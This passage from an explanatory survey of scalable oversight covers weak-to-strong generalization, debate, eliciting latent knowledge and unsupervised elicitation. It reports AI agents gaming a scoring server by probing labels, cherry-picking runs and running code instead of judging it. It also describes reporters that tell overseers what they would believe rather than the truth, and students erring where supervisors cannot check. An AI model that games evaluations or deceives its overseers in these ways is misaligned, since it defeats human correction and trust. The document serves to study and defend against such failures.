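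In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels of the same size, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The copies seem to have followed the majority whether or not it was right, while different models were better at persuading one another of the truth.

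Diversity may not explain the whole difference. The mixed panels had different abilities as well as different blind spots, and the researchers gave their members different personal backgrounds. The experiment did not directly measure how often two models miss the same flaw.

A model may also favour work that resembles its own. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, and they suspected that the judges preferred models from their own family. If each overseer in a chain comes from the same developer as its successor, this preference could make the overseer too lenient at every step.

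Related models don't share every blind spot, however. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the proposer and critic were copies of the same model, yet the model was always better at checking solutions than at producing them. Opus 4.5 also gained more from Opus 4.6's criticism than any other judge gained from its critic, even though the two are from the same family. A copy can catch a mistake that the original made through haste or bad luck, but it is much less likely to catch one caused by a gap in knowledge that both share.

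## How much does a strong model learn from a weaker supervisor?

Debate and chains of overseers are meant to make the overseer's judgements more accurate, whereas weak-to-strong generalization relies on the agent to learn the intended behaviour even though many of those judgements will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) by having small language models supervise much larger ones. The small model stood in for a human overseer and the large one for an AI more capable than people.

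Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then adjust it with a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning). A pretrained model that can write complicated code probably also has some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. An overseer would then only need to indicate that they want good code, without teaching the model to recognise it. This argument therefore allows the overseer to be weaker than the agent, but its main condition is that the agent has already learned what the overseer is trying to get it to do. Burns and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

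### Measuring what the student recovers

The experiment had three steps for each task:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, which then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

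The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the supervisor's score to the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, then PGR is 15/30, or one half. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0. One that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR.

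PGR compares the student with its supervisor and doesn't account for how good the student was before fine-tuning. A student can therefore have a high PGR without having learned much from the labels. Calculating PGR also requires correct labels, so a developer couldn't do it for a task that nobody can judge.

### The results from 2023

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The language tasks were 22 standard datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The chess task was to find the best move in a puzzle. The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred.

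| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With a larger student and the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even for very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Above 40% for some small gaps, near zero with the weakest supervisors | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. With the weakest supervisor, the largest student recovered a median of only about 25%. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

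The poor result on reward modelling matters most for RLHF, which depends on a reward model. At a PGR of 10%, a large reward model judges answers only slightly better than the weak supervisor that labelled its data. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF may work poorly for superhuman models without further research. They measured only how often the reward model picked the preferred answer and did not train an agent against it, which is when the errors that Gao and colleagues studied would appear.

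### Letting the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning penalises the student for disagreeing with its supervisor even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues reduced this problem with a confidence loss, which adds the student's own current answer to the training target. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the target for a yes-or-no question as

(1 − α)w + αs.

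Here w is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", s is 1 if the student currently favours "yes" and 0 otherwise, and α is usually 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student favours "yes". Plain fine-tuning pushes the student towards 0.3, and so towards answering "no". With the confidence loss, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but still answers "yes".

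With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The loss preserves the student's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. Lang and colleagues found that it lowered the student's accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2% when GPT-2 supervised a 14-billion-parameter model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The supervisor's own accuracy was 64.9%, so PGR fell from 4% to −11%.

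Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one. On chess puzzles, they used two intermediate sizes before the final student. These steps kept the student's accuracy rising as the gap between the first supervisor and the final student widened, whereas it had levelled off without them. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This is probably because chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap grew, so smaller gaps offered little advantage on the others.

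For reward modelling, they instead further trained the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without any human ratings. This may have made it easier for the student to tell good answers from bad ones. The extra training raised PGR by roughly 10–20%, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same training.

### Two differences from human oversight

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about people supervising superhuman AI, for two reasons.

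First, human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. Suppose a rater regularly approves programs with the "/safedir" flaw. A student could fit most of the rater's labels by learning to recognise secure programs, but it could fit all of them by learning to predict the rater. The large models in the experiment had no special practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did.

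The student still copied some of the supervisor's errors. On reward modelling with a large gap between the two models, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it began to learn those errors, before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

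*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an online essay with the same title as the paper, argues that a strong enough student with enough data from a weak enough supervisor should eventually learn to mimic that supervisor, and that this becomes easier if the student's pretraining data already includes text written by the weak model. One of the paper's authors told the essayist that they had stopped working on the method because it sometimes fails.

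Second, the pretraining data may already contain human-level answers. The internet is full of discussions of science questions like those in the language tasks, so GPT-4 had probably seen many of the answers in some form. On many tasks, the largest models did nearly as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as with full fine-tuning, which suggests that this knowledge was easy to bring out. A superhuman model might instead develop its most important abilities through reinforcement learning, without seeing examples of them in text.

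To test a case without this advantage, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels. PGR was still about 40–60%, so a student doesn't need to have seen the answers. But people can already recognise objects in photographs, so the result doesn't show that the method works for abilities beyond theirs. The 2025 essay argues that if the method works by bringing out behaviour found in the pretraining data, the best human performance may be its limit. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified model that suitable pretraining makes the effect possible, but that the supervisor's bias eventually stops further improvement.

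### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

The 2023 supervisors labelled the same kind of data they had trained on. Human overseers won't always have that advantage. A radiologist, for example, may misread scans from an unfamiliar machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues trained supervisors on ordinary photographs, then had them label photographs distorted in 19 different ways. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 distortions.

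They improved on this by using several supervisors. Their student starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, then trains on the full set while learning how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it wasn't told which one that was. But the method needs at least one supervisor that performs reasonably well on the new material.

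### Choosing which labels to use

Leaving out some of the wrong labels can also limit the damage they do. Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, PGR rose from 46% to 65% on science questions, from 21% to 35% on questions requiring common sense, and from 4% to 15% on BoolQ.

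In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict, from a weak supervisor's internal activations, whether the supervisor's answer is correct. They then fine-tune the student only on the labels this network rates most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters scored 52.6%. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 87.1% after fine-tuning on the selected labels and 87.0% after fine-tuning on correct labels.

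But the same student scored 79.4% without any fine-tuning and 86.0% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen weak labels. The 2023 formula therefore counts 78% of the gap as recovered before any fine-tuning, and 97% with the randomly chosen labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the student's score before fine-tuning. On that measure, randomly chosen labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement and trusted labels slightly more than 100%.

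Their chess results show a larger benefit. The 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, but 95% of its selected labels were correct.

| Training for the 14-billion-parameter student | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels, random puzzles | 38.1% |
| Supervisor's labels, trusted puzzles | 44.1% |
| Trusted labels, passed through a chain of larger models | 48.2% |
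| Correct labels, same number of puzzles | 39.9% |
| Correct labels, trusted puzzles | 43.6% |

Most of the apparent advantage of weak labels over correct ones comes from the choice of puzzles, as the last row shows. The trusted puzzles were easier on average and seem to have given the student more consistent training. The chain is a new version of bootstrapping in which each student becomes the next supervisor. Without the filter, chaining raised the result only from 38.1% to 39.1%. In another family of models, the largest student reached only 41.5% even with trusted labels, compared with 54.5% with correct labels.

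Deciding which labels to trust still requires some correct labels. The chess filter learned from puzzles with known answers. The mathematics filter learned from easier problems than those the student would learn from, which is closer to what people would have to do when supervising a superhuman model. Training on the labels the filter trusted then gave the student 89–92% of the improvement that correct labels gave, compared with 73–85% for unfiltered labels. The filters became less accurate when the type of task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simple class of students that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits, and that this can't generally be determined from unlabelled data alone.

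### Passing on reasoning skill

A weak model can also write worked solutions for a student to learn from. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on step-by-step mathematics solutions written by much smaller models. They calculated PGR using, as the ceiling, the same student's performance after reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

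| Solutions used | Student's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | – |
| All, from a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 52.0% | 41% |
| Correct only, from the same model | 69.2% | 77% |
| All, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 71.2% | 58% |
| Correct only, from the same model | 79.0% | 94% |
| None, but reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 100% |

In the second row, fine-tuning made the student worse, yet the formula gives 41% because the smaller model scored only 32.2%. The headline figure of 94% comes from using only solutions with correct answers, which requires knowing the answers in advance. Using every solution from the same model recovered 58%. Some solutions with mistakes were still useful, and a supervisor's ability to write well-structured reasoning mattered more than its size or accuracy.

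A student that is already better than the weak model may lose ability by copying it. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, therefore transfer only what reinforcement learning changed in the weak model. They compare copies from before and after that training, and score each possible next piece of text by

log(probability after / probability before).

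Suppose the weak model is choosing between two ways to continue a proof. Training lowered its probability for the first from 60% to 50% and raised the second from 10% to 40%. A student that imitated the weak model would still learn to prefer the first, because it remains more likely. But the formula gives the first a score of −0.18 and the second +1.39, so the student learns to use the second more often.

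On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the weak model scored 51.3% after its training and the student started at 56.7%. Copying the weak model lowered the student's score to about 50%, while transferring the change produced by the weak model's training raised it to 63.1%. A stronger student rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The method also saves compute by running reinforcement learning on the small, weak model. But higher scores from the formula used to transfer the change didn't always mean better mathematics. The formula became unreliable if the student drifted towards text that the weak model wouldn't normally write either before or after training, much as a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

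In both studies, the skill originally came from mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check. The studies show that a strong model can learn from a weaker one's training, but not that it can learn from an overseer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### AI agents looking for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which AI agents did the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum, tools for training models and a server that returned a PGR score for any set of predictions. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Plain fine-tuning had done worst on this kind of task in 2023.

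Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined working time and at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could also invent new methods, so the two results aren't a direct comparison of people and AI on the same task.

Many of the agents' methods combine the supervisor's labels with the student's own predictions. One method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of question, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives answer A a 20% chance of being the better one, but the supervisor chooses A. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions, the chance that A is better rises to 27%. If it is right 90% of the time, the chance rises to 69%. This method reached a PGR of 0.78. Another, which reached 0.93, rewards the student for choosing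 the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. The developer can check this without knowing which answer is better.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Others trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score best. On a coding task where the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected these hacks and disqualified the entries. Limiting the number of submissions didn't help unless the limit was extremely strict.

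Because the agents could check their scores as often as they liked, results on new tasks are better evidence than the 0.97. The best method, with its settings retuned, had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. The researchers tried the Bayes' rule method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training systems. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They tested only one method, and they suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's own opinions well enough.

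Anthropic chose this problem because it has an objective score, and acknowledges that most alignment research doesn't. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train AI researchers to judge work that has no such score. People would then rely on the method in cases where they couldn't calculate PGR to check whether it had worked.

### Accuracy and honest intent

PGR measures how often the student gives the right answer, but not the reasons for its answers. Suppose two students each answer 90% of questions correctly. The first doesn't know the answers to the other 10%, while the second knows every answer but lies whenever lying would help it. If they have the same supervisor and ceiling, they have the same PGR. Burns and colleagues suggest using the method to build reward models and safety classifiers, which would help align other systems. For that purpose, the second student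 could be much more dangerous than the first, because its errors would occur where they do the most damage.

Weak-to-strong generalization can also make models more capable, so the 2025 essay discusses whether it counts as alignment research. According to the essay, the method is relevant to alignment because people lack accurate labels for human values, but success on other tasks wouldn't necessarily solve alignment.

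A later Anthropic study measured behaviour more directly. It used automated researchers to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The methods they found improved safety test scores without reducing capability, and the best one also did well in a separate audit with longer conversations. These tests can catch a model that deceives people while being tested, but a model that behaves well only because it expects to be checked could still pass.

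## Why does weak supervision sometimes work, and when does it mislead?

Weak-to-strong generalization relies on a student that already represents the task, so the supervisor's labels only have to identify it. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) compares such a student to someone who speaks several languages, including Spanish and French, and so has a head start in learning Italian over someone who speaks only English.

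### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar and colleagues prove a theorem for tasks where a model predicts a number, such as an essay's score. Pretraining gives the model a representation, which turns each input into a list of features. Fine-tuning then learns a simple function of those features, such as a weighted sum. Let error(f, g) be the average squared difference between two sets of scores. If the student is the learnable function that best fits the supervisor's labels, then

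error(student, truth) ≤ error(supervisor, truth) − error(student, supervisor).

The last term, called the misfit, is how far the student still disagrees with its supervisor after training. The student improves on the supervisor by at least that much.

For example, suppose the student has a feature that equals 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four essays and can learn any straight-line function of that feature. The true scores lie on such a line, but the supervisor's scores don't.

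| Essay | True score | Supervisor's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 |

The supervisor is always one point off, so its error is 1. The misfit is 0.8, so the student's error can be at most 0.2, which is also its actual error. The student can only fit a straight line, which can't follow the supervisor's uneven scores, so the student smooths out most of the mistakes.

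In the proof, each possible set of scores is a point. The functions the student can learn form a region, and fine-tuning moves the student to the point in that region nearest the supervisor. The theorem assumes that the region contains the truth and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two learnable functions is also learnable. From the student's point, the supervisor and the truth are then at least 90 degrees apart. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

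The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor's quality, but it makes strong assumptions about the student, including that the student can learn the true scoring function. Suppose the student's representation is so poor that it can only give every essay the same score. It settles on 5, which has a misfit of 4 and a true error of 5. The formula would then give an error of at most −3, which is impossible. It fails because the true scoring function is no longer among those the student can learn.

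Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive a bound that needs neither convexity nor a student capable of representing the truth. With R as the supervisor's error and M as the misfit, the student's error is at most

(√R + √M)².

With R = 1 and M = 0.8, this allows an error of about 3.6, compared with 0.2 under the original theorem. More disagreement now raises the limit on the error. So a developer who sees a student disagree with its supervisor can't tell whether the student has improved without some reason to trust the student's representation.

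Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of examples. This version adds error terms that shrink as the representation improves and the sample grows. The sampling terms fall only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as much data. Convexity holds if the developer fine-tunes only the model's last linear layer, but generally fails if they fine-tune the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, where KL divergence replaces squared difference as the measure of misfit.

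Even when every condition holds, the theorem may not guarantee any improvement. If the supervisor gives every essay one point too many, its scores also lie on a straight line. The student reproduces them exactly, so the misfit is 0 and the student's error equals the supervisor's. Weak supervision works when the supervisor's mistakes are hard for the student to express, but systematic mistakes may be easy to express.

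### What pretraining contributes

In other theoretical work, Yao and colleagues study how a student comes to have a good enough representation. They model the task as finding the right direction in a space with very many dimensions. Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which is almost perpendicular to the right one. In 10,000 dimensions, the angle is typically between about 89 and 91 degrees. They show that on hard tasks with limited data, such a student learns almost nothing even from correct labels, so it ends up worse than a weak supervisor.

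Pretraining helps by starting the student close enough to the right direction that training on the weak labels can move it the rest of the way. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts within a limit of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, depending on details of the network, but in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees. Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of versions of the open language models Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Students from early in pretraining failed to outperform their supervisors, while later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly sharp. Success also correlated with how far a model encoded concepts as linear directions in its activations.

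In an ICLR 2025 paper, Wu and Sahai found a similar divide in a simplified linear model. As the model grows very large, the student either generalizes or guesses at random. At NeurIPS 2025, Moniri and Hassani described three ways a student can outperform its supervisor in simple models. It can correct for a supervisor that fitted noise in its training data, it can have a built-in preference for solutions that suit the task better, or it can learn easy features from the supervisor and supply harder ones from its own pretraining.

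Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse the last idea over many training steps, whereas Moniri and Hassani analysed only one. In Awano and Suzuki's setup, pretraining has narrowed the student's search for a feature to an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, but has not identified which feature the task needs. Training on weak labels then finds that feature with about s^(3/2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, whereas a learner without the subspace information would need at least about 10,000.

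Awano and Suzuki also prove that this training preserves what the student knows about other tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can overwrite features that resemble the target. The two methods differ in their inputs as well as their labels, because the weakly supervised student trains on inputs drawn mostly from the relevant subspace. The supervisor's errors limit how accurately the student can find the feature. Awano and Suzuki tested the theory only on synthetic data.

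These results give much less reason for confidence if the student can also accurately predict its supervisor's judgments, because training on the supervisor's labels may then teach it to reproduce those judgments instead of giving the correct answer.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while still producing a video that looks good.

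To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the camera would stop showing the real room. Developers could therefore attach a reporter that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to label confidently, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases. The overseer would then only need an honest answer from the reporter, whereas informed oversight requires the overseer to know everything relevant that the agent knows.

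Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator reports, in human terms, what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| An obvious theft | No | No |
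| A theft hidden by camera tampering | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and both reporters give the same answers in those cases. Both therefore fit the training data perfectly, and the labels don't favour the honest one. If someone mistakenly labels a hidden theft as safe, the human simulator fits better. Because the human simulator always gives the same answer as its supervisor, its misfit is 0, and the theorem from Charikar and colleagues does not guarantee any improvement over the supervisor.

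Christiano and colleagues think the simple training method could plausibly avoid producing the human simulator, because translating what the predictor knows may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a method that works however capable the agent becomes, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible failure.

### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

One proposal is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the result themselves. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, but one that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred, gets it right. The second reporter will fail later if the AI uses a fact about transistors that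 no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people such facts, perhaps with help from debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work as intended, but conclude that the problem would remain. Training a predictor to have some knowledge might take far less computing power than training an assistant to explain it. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. People would then fall behind the predictor unless they used far more computing power on assistants than on the predictor.

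Other proposals penalise features that we would expect a human simulator to have. Simulating a person seems more complicated than looking up a fact, so a developer might favour the simpler reporter. But if the predictor represents the room atom by atom, the translation might be very long, while the complexity of simulating a person stays the same. A developer could also favour reporters that use only early stages of the predictor's calculation, since the video comes at the end. This fails if a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, because the predictor can then calculate what people will believe before it calculates what happens.

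In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited further proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Each winning entry overcame every counterexample published by then, and the organisers then described new counterexamples for the main families of entries.

Sam Marks, one of the winners, suggested requiring answers to change gradually as the world does. If thieves cover the camera with a picture of the room, a little faster on each attempt, a human simulator reports the theft until the switch becomes too fast to see, then suddenly says that the diamond is safe, while a direct translator keeps reporting the theft. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, a large change in the world may only add the word "not" to one of them, so the rule would penalise the direct translator as well.

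These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but they don't show how often it would. The Alignment Research Center itself expects one method, which compresses the predictor's knowledge before the reporter receives it, to produce a mix of honest translation and human imitation in practice.

### Learning without labels

If human labels teach a model to imitate human mistakes, developers could try leaving out the labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, makes two versions of a question, one with "Yes" added and one with "No". It then looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores, as a direction representing truth should.

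Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a more successful method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds coherent, using the score

U = αP − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape a bad start.

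Suppose a model has to label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The labels are easiest for the model to predict from one another when they mark both honesty and correct code as more harmless, because a single idea then explains all four.

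Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared their accuracy with that of CCS and of models trained on correct or human labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

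They also tested ICM on telling which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which the models were much better than people. Five human annotators got about 60% right. ICM reached 79.7%, almost the same as the 80.5% from training on correct labels. ICM can therefore bring out an ability that the overseer lacks. Labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but randomly placed errors gave worse results, so random mistakes don't seem to be harmless here.

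The overseer still has to convey what they want. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence sometimes helps. On this theory, the most coherent labels are those the pretrained model can describe most briefly, so the model's existing knowledge guards against fitting chance patterns in the data. But people's beliefs about a subject can be coherent and easy to describe even when they are wrong, so coherence alone can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

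*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods find truth when something else is more prominent. The tests covered CCS and related methods, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, and "easy-to-hard" training, in which the model learns from correct labels on very simple statements. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

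Nearly every method sorted statements from a political fact-checking website by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were true. The exceptions combined many candidate directions in the model's activations, but these methods didn't work reliably on the other tests.

The methods also had trouble ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones after seeing examples that were 99% or 100% safe. Easy-to-hard training had an AUROC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance) with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. No other method exceeded 0.75. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no agreed answer, as about the maths.

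Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, as the full version of ICM does, and some of their datasets were artificial. But they could see the failures only because they had correct answers. Developers would most want label-free methods where no such answers exist, for example to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, and there developers wouldn't see the same failures.

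### Mistakes where the supervisor can't check

Some experiments test directly whether student models behave well where their supervisor is knowledgeable and badly elsewhere. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had weak language models teach stronger ones to recognise the more harmless of two answers. They then gave the students a conflicting goal, either by adding a reward for leaning towards the harmful answer or by also training them on 4,000 examples that favoured helpfulness.

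The conflict caused students to make mistakes that they didn't make when trained on harmlessness alone. Yang and colleagues' "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that were on examples the student knew and the supervisor didn't. A model counted as knowing an example if a copy trained on correct labels gave the right answer at least 75% probability. Ideally the score would be near zero, and the student would lose accuracy first on examples that neither model knew.

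The scores in the first set of experiments were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest version of GPT-2. They rose with stronger students and fell with stronger supervisors. Part of the rise is automatic, because a stronger student's knowledge covers more examples that its supervisor's doesn't. But in the case Yang and colleagues examined, the score grew faster than the share of those examples.

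An unsure supervisor gives probabilities near 50%, which do little to keep the student on the right answer when another goal conflicts with it. This is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that stronger students increasingly tend to deceive. The same pattern appeared when students were trained only on which answer the supervisor preferred, but an unsure supervisor's preferences are also less reliable. Training only on examples that the supervisor labelled correctly and confidently didn't help, as one would expect if the student had no guidance on the rest. Passing the labels through a model of intermediate size lowered the scores somewhat, perhaps because that model could answer some questions that the supervisor couldn't.

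Osooli and colleagues looked for a related failure in four training pipelines, using Llama models and two datasets of human preferences. Each pipeline paired a supervisor trained by fine-tuning or RLHF with a student trained by fine-tuning or RLAIF. Among the examples the student got wrong, they measured the share on which the student was confidently wrong while the supervisor was unsure. "Confidently wrong" meant giving the right answer a probability below 25%, and "unsure" meant giving it a probability between 25% and 75%.

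| Supervisor's training → student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | HH-RLHF dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning → fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning → RLAIF | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF → fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF → RLAIF | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The share was highest for RLAIF students on both datasets, but the worst kind of supervisor differed between the two. Evidently it matters both how the student learns and where the supervisor is unsure. The best warning sign was the variance of the student's confidence, which had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the failure rate across the eight results, or 0.89 excluding the extreme case of 45.7%. Eight results are too few to establish a general rule, and Osooli and colleagues haven't shown that reducing the variance would prevent the failures.

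Neither experiment shows that a student meant to deceive anyone. A student that is confidently wrong may not know the right answer, and Osooli and colleagues' measure doesn't test whether it does. An overseer who has to rely on the student's answers will find an honest mistake of this kind just as hard to notice as a lie.

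## What can a weaker overseer check without matching the agent's ability?

An overseer doesn't need to understand how an agent found an answer if the agent can supply evidence that the overseer can check with a simple procedure. The clearest examples come from mathematics. In the programming language Lean, people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks each proof, and a theorem counts as proved only if the kernel accepts it.

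### How a small program checks a hard proof

Suppose someone wants to prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². The usual proof shows that this is true when n is 0, and that if it is true for n then it is true for n + 1, because

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

One of the kernel's fixed rules lets anyone who has proved both parts conclude that the claim holds for every n. The kernel checks that both parts are there, that each follows from earlier steps, and that the conclusion has the form the rule allows. It doesn't have to work out why this approach was a good idea, which is what takes ability.

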